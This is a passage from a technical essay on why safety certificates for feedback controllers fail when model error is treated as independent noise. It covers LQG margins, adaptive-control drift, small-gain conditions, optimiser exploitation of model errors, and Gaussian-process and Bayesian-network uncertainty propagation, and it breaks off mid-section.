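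The variance of a pooled record is the average variance within runs plus the variance of the run averages. In this record the first part is zero and the second is 0.0004. If the residuals were independent noise, nearly all the variance would be within runs, and the averages of 100-step runs would differ by only about 0.02/√100, or two millimetres. Here they differ by centimetres. An engineer who recorded where each run began can therefore test for this mistake simply by comparing the run averages.

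The car's position also depends on the wind direction. If every run starts in the middle of the lane, a car that is right of centre must have a wind pushing it to the right, so m(x) is +0.02 for positive x and −0.02 for negative x. This is the outward push described at the end of the first section, and it would show up in a plot of residual against position. If the runs start from many different positions, the pattern in the plot becomes blurred, but the wind can still be worked out from the previous residual, so the conditional mean given the past remains far from zero.

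### A residual proportional to the state

A residual that follows the state can be much larger during a run than in the recorded data, while a constant residual at least stays the size the engineer measured.

Let the residual be 0.04x. An error like this could come from a steering system that is weaker than its data sheet claims, so that the controller corrects less than the model predicts. The engineer records short runs that begin near the middle of the lane, in which the root-mean-square deviation is ten centimetres. The residuals have a root mean square of four millimetres, and if the runs cover both sides equally, their average is zero. (Refitting the model to this record by least squares would have revealed the error. The example assumes that the model came from a data sheet or from older measurements.)

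With a standard deviation of 0.004, β is 0.000016. For a car that starts half a metre from the middle, η is 0.25, and the certified probability for 100 steps is

1 − (0.25 + 0.000016 × 100) = 0.7484

or about 0.748. Almost the whole of the missing 0.25 comes from the starting position, and the noise contributes only 0.0016.

The actual closed loop is x⁺ = 0.99x + 0.04x = 1.03x. The deviation grows by three per cent per step, and the car leaves the lane at step 24. The expectation formula gives the same result. Its three terms, 0.9801x², 0.0792x² and 0.0016x², add up to 1.0609x², the square of 1.03x. At the edge, x² grows by 0.0609 per step, about 3,800 times the β in the certificate. Integral action doesn't help, because the loop remains unstable whatever multiple of the running sum the controller subtracts.

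The sign of the residual matters as much as its size. If the residual were −0.04x, the loop would be x⁺ = 0.95x, and the car would return to the middle faster than the model predicts. The record would have the same mean and standard deviation whether the residual was 0.04x or −0.04x, so these two statistics cannot be used to tell a loop that is safer than its model from an unstable one.

Wrong parameters also cause such residuals in more realistic systems. Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProBF*, simulated a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane past a forbidden disc. The model assumed a mass of 1.5 and a moment of inertia of 1.3, but the true values were 1.8 and 1.1. A safety filter changed each command only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier condition. When the filter relied on the model alone, the quadrotor flew into the disc.

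The researchers then learned the error in the barrier's predicted rate of change with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function at each point and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. In the notation above, this amounts to estimating m(x) from data instead of setting it to zero. Over nine repetitions of the training, with ten test flights each, the quadrotor violated safety in 11.1 per cent of flights on average, compared with 38.8 per cent when a neural network learned the error but gave no standard deviation. In a similar test on a simulated Segway, the rates were 24 per cent with the Gaussian process and 47 per cent with the neural network, and most of the violations were small.

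Estimating the mean and its uncertainty clearly helped, but a quarter of the Segway trials still failed, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues guarantee a probability only for each moment separately, not for a whole run, and only if the Gaussian process describes the error correctly. On the Segway they began with a margin of one standard deviation, which corresponds to a probability of 84 per cent at each moment, and reduced the margin whenever no command could satisfy the condition.

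### Stability under additive noise

The 1.03 example changes more than the size of the disturbance. It turns a loop that returns to the middle into one that runs away from it. Independent additive noise can never do this in a linear loop. After N steps of x⁺ = ax + v, the state is

x_N = a^N·x₀ + (a^(N−1)·v₀ + … + a·v_(N−2) + v_(N−1))

The part in brackets does not depend on where the run started. If two cars start from different positions and receive the same noise, the distance between them after N steps is a^N times the initial distance, however strong the noise is. This shrinks to zero if |a| < 1. With several state variables, a matrix A replaces a, and the loop is stable if all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1, a condition that does not involve the noise.

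A residual Δx, by contrast, changes the matrix from A to A + Δ and so moves the eigenvalues. An engineer who models this residual as independent additive noise therefore assumes that it does not affect stability. Whether the certified probability is high or low, the calculation cannot show that the residual makes the real loop unstable.

Hidden states can have the same effect without any direct error in the model's coefficients. Suppose the residual equals a hidden state z, which keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next and also picks up 0.2 per cent of the car's deviation:

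x⁺ = 0.99x + z
z⁺ = 0.9z + 0.002x

Each equation is stable without the other variable. Together they have an eigenvalue of about 1.008, so the deviation eventually grows by 0.8 per cent per step. If the hidden state picked up less than 0.1 per cent of the deviation, the loop would be stable. An engineer who sees only the residuals would notice that they are strongly correlated in time, but could easily mistake them for slowly varying wind. The difference matters for stability because wind would not respond to the car's position.

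### Optimal controllers without a margin

Control theory faced this problem on a large scale in the 1970s. The dominant design method was LQG, named after its assumptions of a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. An LQG controller multiplies a Kalman filter's estimate of the state by a fixed gain to compute the command. If the plant and the noise match the model, no other controller achieves a lower average cost.

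Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe attempts to apply LQG to realistic problems. In one classified study, a controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins, which measure how far the plant may depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. Safonov was a leading contributor to the theory of such margins, so this is a participant's account, but later mathematical work supports it.

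If the controller can measure the full state, the optimal gain tolerates any increase in the strength of its commands and any reduction of up to half. Safonov and Fan credit this result to a 1975 thesis by P. K. Wong. That result did not establish which margins survive when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed in that case.

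His proof is a single counterexample with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let q be the weight that the cost places on the state, and let σ be the intensity of the assumed process noise (in this example, not a standard deviation). Suppose the real plant responds to each command m times as strongly as the model predicts. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop is unstable whenever

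(m − 1)·d·f > 1

For q = σ = 1, the closed loop is unstable if the plant responds about 5.6 per cent more strongly than expected. For q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, and an excess of 1 per cent is enough. For q and σ near 10,000, about 0.01 per cent is enough. There is a similar limit for plants that respond too weakly.

The residual in this example is (m − 1) times the modelled effect of the command. The command depends on the estimated state, so the residual follows the state, and independent noise cannot represent it. Increasing σ makes matters worse here, although Doyle remarked that designers had often regarded assuming larger noise as an informal way to make a controller less sensitive to model errors. As the previous section showed, inflating the noise helps a Kalman filter by itself, but Doyle's example shows that the benefit need not extend to a closed loop that uses the filter.

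Fictitious noise can still be useful in design. Doyle and Stein (1981), in *Multivariable feedback design*, describe a procedure that, for a suitable class of plants, adjusts the filter so that the loop's stability margins approach those of a controller with full measurements. Usually, the engineer does this by adding fictitious noise where the commands enter the plant. This noise is only a way of tuning the controller, so the engineer still has to check, without using the noise model, whether the tuned loop tolerates the expected model error.

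### Adaptive controllers and a hidden fast mode

A few years later, adaptive control had a similar problem. An adaptive controller changes its own gains while the plant runs, to make the plant behave like a chosen reference model. By 1980, theorists had proved several such algorithms stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Any fast unmodeled dynamics would violate this assumption.

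Their example has a modelled part, 2/(s + 1), which responds to a command over about a second. (These are transfer functions, which describe how a plant responds to signals of different frequencies s.) The true plant also contains the factor

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

This factor has a fast, well-damped response that settles within a fraction of a second. It is close to 1 for slow signals, so slow experiments would hardly reveal it. Under fixed-gain feedback, the modelled part is stable for every positive gain K, but the true plant becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17 and then oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

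A fixed controller with a moderate gain would never reach that limit, but the adaptive controller does because its gains drift. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal and the tracking error. If a sinusoidal disturbance affects the measurement, the same sinusoid appears in both factors. Their product can then have a nonzero average even if each factor averages zero, just as sin t averages zero but sin²t averages one half. The gain therefore keeps growing. Likewise, the cross term x·m(x) can have a nonzero average even when x and m(x) each average zero.

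In one simulation, the reference was constant at 2 and the disturbance was 0.5 sin 8t. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but a feedback gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3, with a reference of zero, also led to instability, but more slowly. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that persistent sinusoidal disturbances of any frequency and any amplitude, however small, cause this drift. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance roughly quadruples the time.

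This result is consistent with the calculation for linear loops. The researchers note that disturbances do not affect the stability of linear controllers without adaptation. Adaptation makes the loop nonlinear, so even an external disturbance can destabilise it. In the example, the output looked normal for most of the run, so a normal-looking record is weak evidence of stability.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded more harshly, in a report with the same title, that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where the engineer can guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a known stable backup controller. In a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström agreed that the problem was real but pointed to practical remedies, which he summed up as "don't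 fit a model to bad data". Adaptive systems in use often monitored whether their signals were informative enough, and added test signals or switched the adaptation off if they were not.

After the criticism, researchers developed various modifications to adaptive control to address the instabilities, and it later became widely used in industry, according to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). One modification, projection, confines the adapting gains to a bounded set. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. They analysed the unmodeled dynamics as part of the feedback loop rather than replacing them with noise.

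### The small-gain condition

For fixed controllers, the main reply to Doyle's counterexample predates it. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, set out to judge the stability of a feedback loop from coarse facts about its parts, without assuming that they are linear or constant in time. The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. His small-gain theorem states that signals in a loop stay bounded if the gains around the loop multiply to less than one.

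To apply it to model error, treat the modelled closed loop as one part and the model error as the other. The first part turns residuals into deviations, and the second turns deviations back into residuals. Measure a signal's size by the square root of the sum of its squares over the run, and write ‖x‖ and ‖e‖ for the sizes of the deviations and residuals. For the lane model x⁺ = 0.99x + e, the gain from e to x is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so

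‖x‖ ≤ 100‖e‖ + c

where c depends only on the starting position. If the model error satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ δ‖x‖, then

‖x‖ ≤ 100δ‖x‖ + c, and hence ‖x‖ ≤ c/(1 − 100δ) if δ < 0.01

The deviations remain bounded for every model error whose gain is below 0.01, whether the error is linear, changes over time or contains hidden states. The residual 0.04x has a gain of 0.04, which exceeds this limit. The hidden state z of the earlier example also exceeds it, because a steady deviation produces a residual 0.002/(1 − 0.9) = 0.02 times as large. Both loops are unstable. The limit cannot be raised, since the residual 0.01x gives the loop x⁺ = x, in which a deviation never shrinks.

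A single gain for all signals is often too crude, because models tend to be good at low frequencies and poor at high ones. Doyle and Stein therefore state the condition separately for each frequency. Let ℓ(ω) be the largest relative error of the model at frequency ω, and let T(ω) be the factor by which the modelled closed loop transmits a command at that frequency. If the modelled loop is stable, the real loop is stable for every error within the limits exactly when

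|T(ω)|·ℓ(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

If the condition fails, some error within the limits makes the loop unstable. The plant may not have that particular error, so the condition can be pessimistic about an individual plant. It is not pessimistic in the example of Rohrs and colleagues. With the actual relative error of that model and a fixed feedback gain, the condition holds up to a gain of about 17, which is also where the true plant becomes unstable.

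Doyle and Stein also warn against testing one control channel at a time. In their two-channel example, each channel looks very robust by itself, but simultaneous changes of about ten per cent in both could make the loop unstable. Similarly, checking each residual component only against its own state variable would be a mistake, because the cross term for several variables also contains products of different components.

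The small-gain condition requires a limit on how strongly the residual can respond to the state but, unlike the noise assumption, requires nothing about the residual's distribution. It guarantees only that signals remain bounded, and the bound may lie outside the lane. A constant push adds to that bound, because the limit ‖e‖ ≤ δ‖x‖ does not cover a residual that persists at x = 0. A separate safety calculation therefore still has to account for biases and noise.

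### Optimisation and favourable errors

So far we have treated the model error as a given function that the controller happens to encounter. A controller optimised on the model is more likely to encounter the errors that matter, because optimisation selects for them.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 manoeuvres that would all leave the car equally far from the edge of its lane. The model's prediction of this distance has an independent Gaussian error for each manoeuvre, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two centimetres. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the largest predicted distance. On average, that prediction is too large by 3.2 standard deviations, or 6.5 centimetres. The error averages zero over all the manoeuvres, but not over the ones the planner chooses. If the manoeuvres differ in quality, the effect is smaller, but the chosen prediction is still too optimistic on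 average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

For a barrier certificate, a prediction is optimistic if it places the car closer to the middle than the car turns out to be. The residual then points outwards, so the cross term is positive. Optimisation therefore tends to give m(x) the sign that breaks condition 4, even if the residuals recorded under an earlier controller averaged zero at every state and input.

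Reinforcement learning makes the effect stronger, because the policy can exploit a favourable error over many steps. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual action keeps the plant safe, training on the model rewards that action, and the policy learns to return to the states where the model makes this error. Data from those states could correct the model, but such data is often scarce because nothing led the controller that produced the training data to visit them.

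In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a policy entirely inside this learned model. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When the model's predictions had little randomness, the policy survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, roughly the same as random play.

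Adding randomness to the model reduced the problem. At a higher setting, the policy survived for about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the real game, but at a still higher setting its score in the real game fell to about 750. The noise made the favourable errors less reliable, so the policy gained less by exploiting them. This is a good reason to add noise when training a controller, but it does not support a certificate that treats the remaining errors as noise. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by testing the policies in the real game.

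Doyle's counterexample has the same pattern without any learning. As q and σ grow, the controller that is optimal for the assumed noise relies more heavily on the model, and the error it can tolerate falls from several per cent to 0.01 per cent.

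## Model error redrawn at every time step

An engineer rarely knows the model error exactly, but can describe it with a probability distribution over the functions it might be. The plant corresponds to one draw from this distribution, and that draw stays the same for the whole run. Many prediction methods instead draw a new function at every step, independently of the earlier draws. This treats the model error as noise, even if the distribution describes the engineer's uncertainty correctly.

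### Distributions over functions

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions f for which the values of f at any finite set of states are jointly Gaussian. A mean function μ(x) gives their averages, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the function f can change. If ℓ is 10 centimetres in the lane example, the values of f at two positions have a correlation of 0.98 when the positions are 2 centimetres apart and about 0.01 when they are 30 centimetres apart. Recorded transitions narrow the distribution, and the result, called the posterior, is also a Gaussian process with its own mean and covariance.

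A Bayesian neural network is a distribution over a network's weights. Each set of weights defines one function, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over functions. The posterior has no usable formula, so researchers approximate it.

The mean and variance of f at the present state are enough to predict one step, but predicting a hundred steps also requires knowing how the errors at successive states are related, which cannot be determined from the variances alone. The usual method leaves this relation out. It predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, passes that distribution through the model, adds the variance of f at the new state, and repeats. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari et al., 2025) reviews this family of methods, one of which writes f as its mean plus a random remainder and explicitly treats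 the remainder as "process noise". These methods remain in use because they take little computation. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), for example, iterates one-step predictions in this way to control chemical batch processes.

### Constant and redrawn errors

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, show the effect of redrawing with four small systems. The first has an unknown offset θ that stays constant during a run:

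x⁺ = 0.95x + θ + w

Here θ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and w is ordinary noise with standard deviation 1. The second system is the same as the first, except that it draws a new, independent θ at every step. In the other two, θ is an error in the gain, so x is multiplied by 0.95 + θ. One keeps θ constant and the other redraws it at every step.

Each pair of systems represents two Gaussian processes with the same mean and variance at each individual state. For the offset, a length scale of 10 makes f − 0.95x nearly constant, while a length scale of 0.1 makes its values at neighbouring states almost independent. In 20,000 simulated trajectories, the states spread much more when θ was constant. The usual prediction method gives the same, narrower spread for both systems in a pair because it uses only the variance at each individual state.

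The long-run spread for the offset follows from the two formulas in the previous section for a bias and for independent noise. Let a be the gain. A constant offset eventually moves the state by θ/(1 − a), which has a standard deviation of σ/(1 − a), or 20σ for a = 0.95. A redrawn offset gives a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − a²), or about 3.2σ. Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a), the ratio of the two is

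√((1 + a)/(1 − a))

which is about 6.2 for a = 0.95 and 14 for the lane example's 0.99. The ordinary noise w adds the same variance in both cases.

Suppose the car's residual is an offset that is constant within each run but varies between runs, with mean zero and standard deviation two centimetres. After 100 steps, the car's position has a standard deviation of 1.27 metres, compared with 13 centimetres if the offset were redrawn at every step. If the offset is Gaussian, the car stays in its lane with probability 0.57, but the certified probability is 0.96.

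Condition 4 of the barrier theorem appears to hold for this car. Averaging over θ at a fixed x gives

E[(0.99x + θ)²] = 0.9801x² + 0.0004

with no cross term. But this calculation treats θ as independent of x, which is true only at the start. As with the crosswinds in the previous section, x and θ soon have the same sign. By step 100 the average of the cross term 2 × 0.99·x·θ is 0.05, about 125 times the permitted growth β.

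Redrawing an uncertain gain at every step can hide an instability. Let θ have a standard deviation of 0.1. If θ is constant and above 0.05, the plant has a gain above 1 and is unstable, which happens in 31 per cent of draws. If θ is redrawn at every step, each step multiplies the expected square of x by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125, apart from the added noise. The predicted spread therefore stays bounded, even though nearly a third of the possible constant-θ plants are unstable.

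Hewing and colleagues express the independence assumption as a change to one covariance matrix. The block in row i and column j of the full matrix is the covariance between the function's values at steps i and j. The usual method keeps only the diagonal blocks and sets the others to zero, which discards 9,900 of the 10,000 blocks in a 100-step run. If the error is a constant offset, every entry in the full matrix equals σ². In the loop x⁺ = x + e, the variance of the final position is the sum of all the entries, so the usual method makes it 100 times too small.

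### Smaller time steps

In *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022), the same problem appears in continuous time, where it gets worse as the calculation gets finer. Their simplest plant obeys

dx/dt = −cx + B

where c is known and B is a constant drawn once from a Gaussian with variance s². The state settles at B/c, so its long-run variance is s²/c².

To compute this numerically, an engineer can divide time into steps of length h and update x to x + h(−cx + B), which is Euler's method. If the variance calculation treats B as independent of x at each step, the predicted long-run variance is

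(s²/c²) · ch/(2 − ch)

For c = 1 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the predicted standard deviation is 23 per cent of the correct value. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it is 7 per cent. The predicted uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller, although smaller steps should make a numerical method more accurate, so an engineer could make almost any plant of this kind look safe by choosing a small enough step.

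The factor ch/(2 − ch) is the ratio (1 − a)/(1 + a) from the offset example with a = 1 − ch, the number that one Euler step multiplies x by. Solving each step exactly changes the factor to tanh(ch/2), which is almost the same for small steps, so the result is not caused by Euler's approximation.

Ridderbusch and colleagues trace the error to a missing covariance in a widely used derivation that Agathe Girard and colleagues published in 2003. The derivation treats the present state as independent of the unknown function. This is correct for the initial state but not for later states, which depend on the function. Restoring the covariance gives the correct variance in the linear example. Ridderbusch and colleagues also tested a nonlinear plant, dx/dt = x cos x, with a Gaussian process fitted to nine noisy data points, and used 5,000 functions sampled from the posterior as a reference. The prediction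 that treated steps as independent differed substantially from this reference, and the difference grew as the steps became shorter.

They are cautious about how far this applies to models that learn the next state directly. For such models, a shorter step usually means more frequent measurements. The extra data reduces the uncertainty about f, which may partly mask the underestimate.

### Weights resampled inside a certificate

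Formal certificates can contain the same assumption. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) and *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) model the plant as a Bayesian neural network with additive Gaussian noise. The certified property is that the state reaches a goal region within N steps without first leaving the safe set.

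The calculation works backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At step N, V_N(x) is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps, V_k(x) is 1 in the goal region, 0 outside both the goal region and the safe set, and otherwise

V_k(x) = E[V_{k+1}(x⁺) | x]

The average is over both the noise and the weights. Since it has no exact formula, Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound for each cell. To get each bound, they find sets of weights that are certain to send the whole cell to states with a high enough V_{k+1}, as long as the noise stays within a chosen range.

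This recursion is valid only if the process is Markov, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. If the weights stay fixed throughout a trajectory, the process is not Markov, because earlier transitions contain information about the weights and therefore about the next transition. Redrawing the weights at every time step removes this dependence. In a remark in the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues state that the weights "are not kept fixed during each trajectory" and are sampled again at each time step, which they describe as common in the literature. The 2021 paper uses the same transition probabilities without the remark.

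The result is therefore a valid lower bound on the probability of success for a process that receives new weights at every step, under the given controller and one particular approximate posterior. It doesn't apply to a single network drawn from that posterior and kept for the whole run, so it doesn't apply to the plant either, even if one of the networks describes the plant perfectly.

Redrawing the function at every step can raise the probability of safety from zero to at least 0.96. Suppose the posterior for the car contains only two functions, 0.99x + 0.02 and 0.99x − 0.02, with equal probability. These match the two crosswinds in the previous section, so under either function the probability of staying in the lane for 100 steps is zero. If the function is redrawn at every step, the residual is an independent coin flip between +2 and −2 centimetres. The barrier certificate of 0.96 is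 then correct for the redrawn process, and an exact backward recursion would give at least as high a probability.

Wicker and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that the certified probability may be wrong if the posterior is flawed. The two-function example shows that it can be wrong even if the posterior is accurate. Their numerical checks don't test the resampling either, because they compare the bound with simulations of the learned model. For a simulated puck, the average certified probability was 0.44 and the average simulated probability was 0.74. After they optimised the controller for a higher bound, the figures were 0.96 and 0.99. This is good evidence that the bound can be tight for the model's process, but the plant may still behave differently.

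A backward recursion is also possible with fixed weights. For any single network, the only remaining randomness is the noise, so the process is Markov. An engineer could average the results over many sampled networks, but would have to run the whole recursion separately for each one.

Redrawing the weights also affects which controllers look best. Wicker and colleagues consider only controllers that use the present state and the time, because in their setting no controller with a longer memory can do better. But memory is useful when the plant stays the same. Integral action, for example, uses past errors to correct a constant bias. If the bias changed independently at every step, past errors would not help predict the next bias.

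### Ensembles that switch or keep a member

Reinforcement learning researchers often use an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same task, in place of a full distribution over functions, and they face the same choice when they predict a trajectory. For each simulated trajectory, PETS, introduced by Kurtland Chua and colleagues in 2018, can either switch to a randomly chosen network at every step or keep one network throughout. Keeping one network matches a plant whose dynamics do not change with time. MBPO, a widely used method from 2019 by Michael Janner and colleagues, picks a network at random at every step.

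Replacing a constant model error with one redrawn at every time step does less harm in short predictions. For a gain near 1, a constant offset spreads the state about √k times as much as a redrawn one after k steps. The factor is 1 after one step, 2.2 after five and 10 after a hundred. The replacement is therefore much less of a problem in training methods that use short simulated trajectories than in a safety certificate for a long run.

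A recent paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, combines the ensemble's networks into one average model and one noise estimate, rather than switching between networks or keeping one. It uses their disagreement only to define a "certain set" of states and inputs, where the estimated noise variance is a large enough share of the total variance. Planned trajectories must stay inside this set, and the method propagates only the noise along them. The guarantee assumes that the average model has negligible bias in the set.

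The longer the prediction, the smaller the bias must be to be negligible. Suppose the threshold for the share is 90 per cent and the noise in the lane example has a standard deviation of two centimetres. The disagreement can then have a standard deviation of up to 0.67 centimetres. If the average model has a constant error of this size, the error moves the car about six centimetres in ten steps, roughly the same as the standard deviation due to noise. After 100 steps, it has moved the car 42 centimetres, compared with 13 for the noise. The filter plans again from the measured state at every step, so each prediction only has to cover the planning horizon. But the filter's guarantee that the predicted sets contain the true trajectories still depends on the assumption about bias.

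### Keeping one function for the whole run

The direct remedy is to simulate many runs, drawing one function at the start of each run and using it throughout. This is easy with a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble, because the engineer can keep one set of weights for the whole run. It is harder with a Gaussian process, because a complete function has infinitely many values.

Hewing and colleagues describe an exact method that draws values only at the states a trajectory visits. The engineer begins at the starting state, draws the next state from the Gaussian process, adds this simulated transition to the data as if it were a real measurement, and updates the process before drawing again. If the first draw pushes the car 1.5 centimetres to the right and the length scale is long, the updated process predicts a similar push at the next step. Repeating this produces a sample from the true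 distribution of trajectories. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the run makes each sample take about eight times as long.

A faster method approximates f by a weighted sum of a fixed set of basis functions, such as cosines with random frequencies. The engineer draws the weights once, which gives an explicit function for the whole run. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In the four small systems, ten basis functions gave almost the same results as exact sampling, but Hewing and colleagues expect complex applications to need hundreds or a few thousand. With too few basis functions, the sampled functions may leave out errors that the plant could have.

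An engineer can also avoid sampling by linearising the model around the predicted mean trajectory and using the full covariance matrix instead of only its diagonal blocks. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of steps, rather than linearly as in the usual method. This approach was almost perfect for the uncertain offset but produced significant errors for the uncertain gain. In the gain example, the uncertainty about f is proportional to the distance from zero. The mean trajectory approaches zero, so the method calculates almost no uncertainty there, even though some of the possible plants are moving away from zero.

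The continuous-time method of Ridderbusch and colleagues also linearises along the mean. It matched the sampled results well in their main example, but it has a similar weakness because it can represent only one cluster of trajectories. Near an unstable equilibrium, the true trajectories split into two groups that move in opposite directions. Ridderbusch and colleagues developed the method for one state variable and leave the extension to several for future work.

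Another way to avoid redrawing the error is to learn a separate model for each prediction length. For example, one model predicts ten steps ahead directly, which replaces ten applications of a one-step model. Scampicchio and colleagues note that this gives an exact Gaussian prediction at every step. But the functions become more complicated and their inputs longer as the horizon grows, so most controllers based on Gaussian processes still iterate a one-step model.

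### Guarantees from sampled functions

Sampled functions can also support a guarantee. Suppose an engineer simulates the car with a fixed controller, drawing a new function and new noise for each run and holding the function constant within the run. If 74 such runs all stay in the lane, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.96. Certifying 0.99 at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. The required number of runs does not depend on how complicated the functions are. These probabilities refer to plants drawn from the posterior, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the posterior.

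This calculation requires the controller to be fixed before the functions are drawn. A controller that plans with the same samples can exploit their gaps, as the planner in the previous section exploited favourable errors. Scampicchio and colleagues describe methods that use samples to tighten the safety limits during planning. One of these guarantees safety over a whole run with a chosen probability, but only if the plant's distribution exactly matches the Gaussian process and the planning horizon shrinks towards a fixed end time. It also needs a computationally intensive offline calculation for each starting state.

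*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Zeilinger, 2025) gives a number of sampled functions that is enough to construct a set that, with high probability, contains the states the true plant can reach. A controller based on this set can keep finding safe plans and guarantees safety and stability with high probability. The method is demonstrated on two numerical examples, so how many samples a larger plant would need in practice remains an open question. Other proofs avoid sampling by enclosing the whole function in a band likely to contain it.

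### When redrawing is conservative

Redrawing a constant error at every step overstates the risk when a is negative, because the ratio √((1 + a)/(1 − a)) is then below 1. An example is a loop whose controller overcorrects and sends the state to the other side at every step. A constant offset then pushes outwards at one step and inwards at the next, so its effects largely cancel. For a = −0.95, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.5σ for a constant offset and 3.2σ for a redrawn one. Such loops are unusual, because if the deviation decays smoothly with time constant T and the controller samples at intervals Δ, then a = exp(−Δ/T), which is always positive and is close to 1 when sampling is fast.

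Redrawing is also conservative when errors do not build up in the state. Suppose half the networks in a posterior never fail, and the other half fail with probability 0.01 at each step, regardless of the state. If one network is kept throughout, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.68. If a new network is drawn at every step, almost every run uses some of the networks that can fail, and the probability is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.61. In general, if q is a network's probability of surviving one step, the average of q^N is at least the Nth power of the average of q.

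For the car with a constant Gaussian offset, the simple certificate overstates safety on short runs and understates it on long ones. At 100 steps it gives a probability of 0.96, while the true figure is 0.57. The offset has a 0.38 probability of being smaller than one centimetre, in which case the controller can hold the car in its lane indefinitely. The certificate falls by 0.0004 per step, so it drops below 0.38 after about 1,540 steps and understates the car's safety from then on.

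Iterated predictions may also be conservative because of other approximations. In *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), a simulated car that used one-step uncertainty propagation found no acceptable plan after 1.5 seconds, but it completed the manoeuvre with a Gaussian process that predicted several steps ahead. The paper attributes the failure to overestimates of uncertainty that grew along the horizon. An engineer therefore cannot tell from an iterated prediction alone whether it is too cautious or not cautious enough, but simulating some runs with the function held fixed would show which.

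## What the certified probability refers to

The car with a constant Gaussian offset stays in its lane for 100 steps with probability 0.57. If the offset is a permanent property of each car, a car with an offset below 1.58 centimetres stays in its lane on every run, and a car with a larger offset leaves on every run. The 0.57 is then the probability that a randomly chosen car is one that stays in its lane, not the chance that a particular car will do so on a given run. A certified 0.96 also needs a statement of what is random, because several things in a safety proof can be random and the number means something different for each.

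### Four sources of randomness

Let θ be everything fixed about one plant, including its model error. Let S be the event that the plant stays safe for N steps, and let D be the data used for the model and the proof.

The barrier theorem concerns the noise. If its conditions hold for the plant, then

P(S | θ, x₀) ≥ 0.96 for every starting state x₀ in X₀

Here the plant and the starting state are fixed, and only the noise changes between runs. If an engineer ran this plant repeatedly from its worst starting state, the long-run share of safe runs would be at least 96 per cent. Most readers of a certificate probably understand the number this way.

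The starting state can also be random. If ρ is its distribution, the probability of a safe run is the average

P(S | θ) = ∫ P(S | θ, x₀) ρ(x₀) dx₀

This average can be high even for an unstable loop. The car x⁺ = 1.03x stays in its lane for 100 steps if it starts within 5.2 centimetres of the middle. If its starting positions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, it stays in its lane for 100 steps with probability 0.96. Over 200 steps the probability is below 0.09.

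A third possibility is that the plant itself is random, with distribution π:

P(S) = ∫ P(S | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here π may describe a real population, such as the drones that leave a factory. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* explains reliability in this sense as the proportion of systems that meet a requirement when many go into service. But π may also be a prior or posterior that expresses an engineer's beliefs about a single plant. The guarantees from sampled functions in the previous section refer to a π of the second kind.

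Finally, the data are random, which leads to statements of the form

P_D[ P(S | θ, x₀) ≥ 0.96 ] ≥ 0.95

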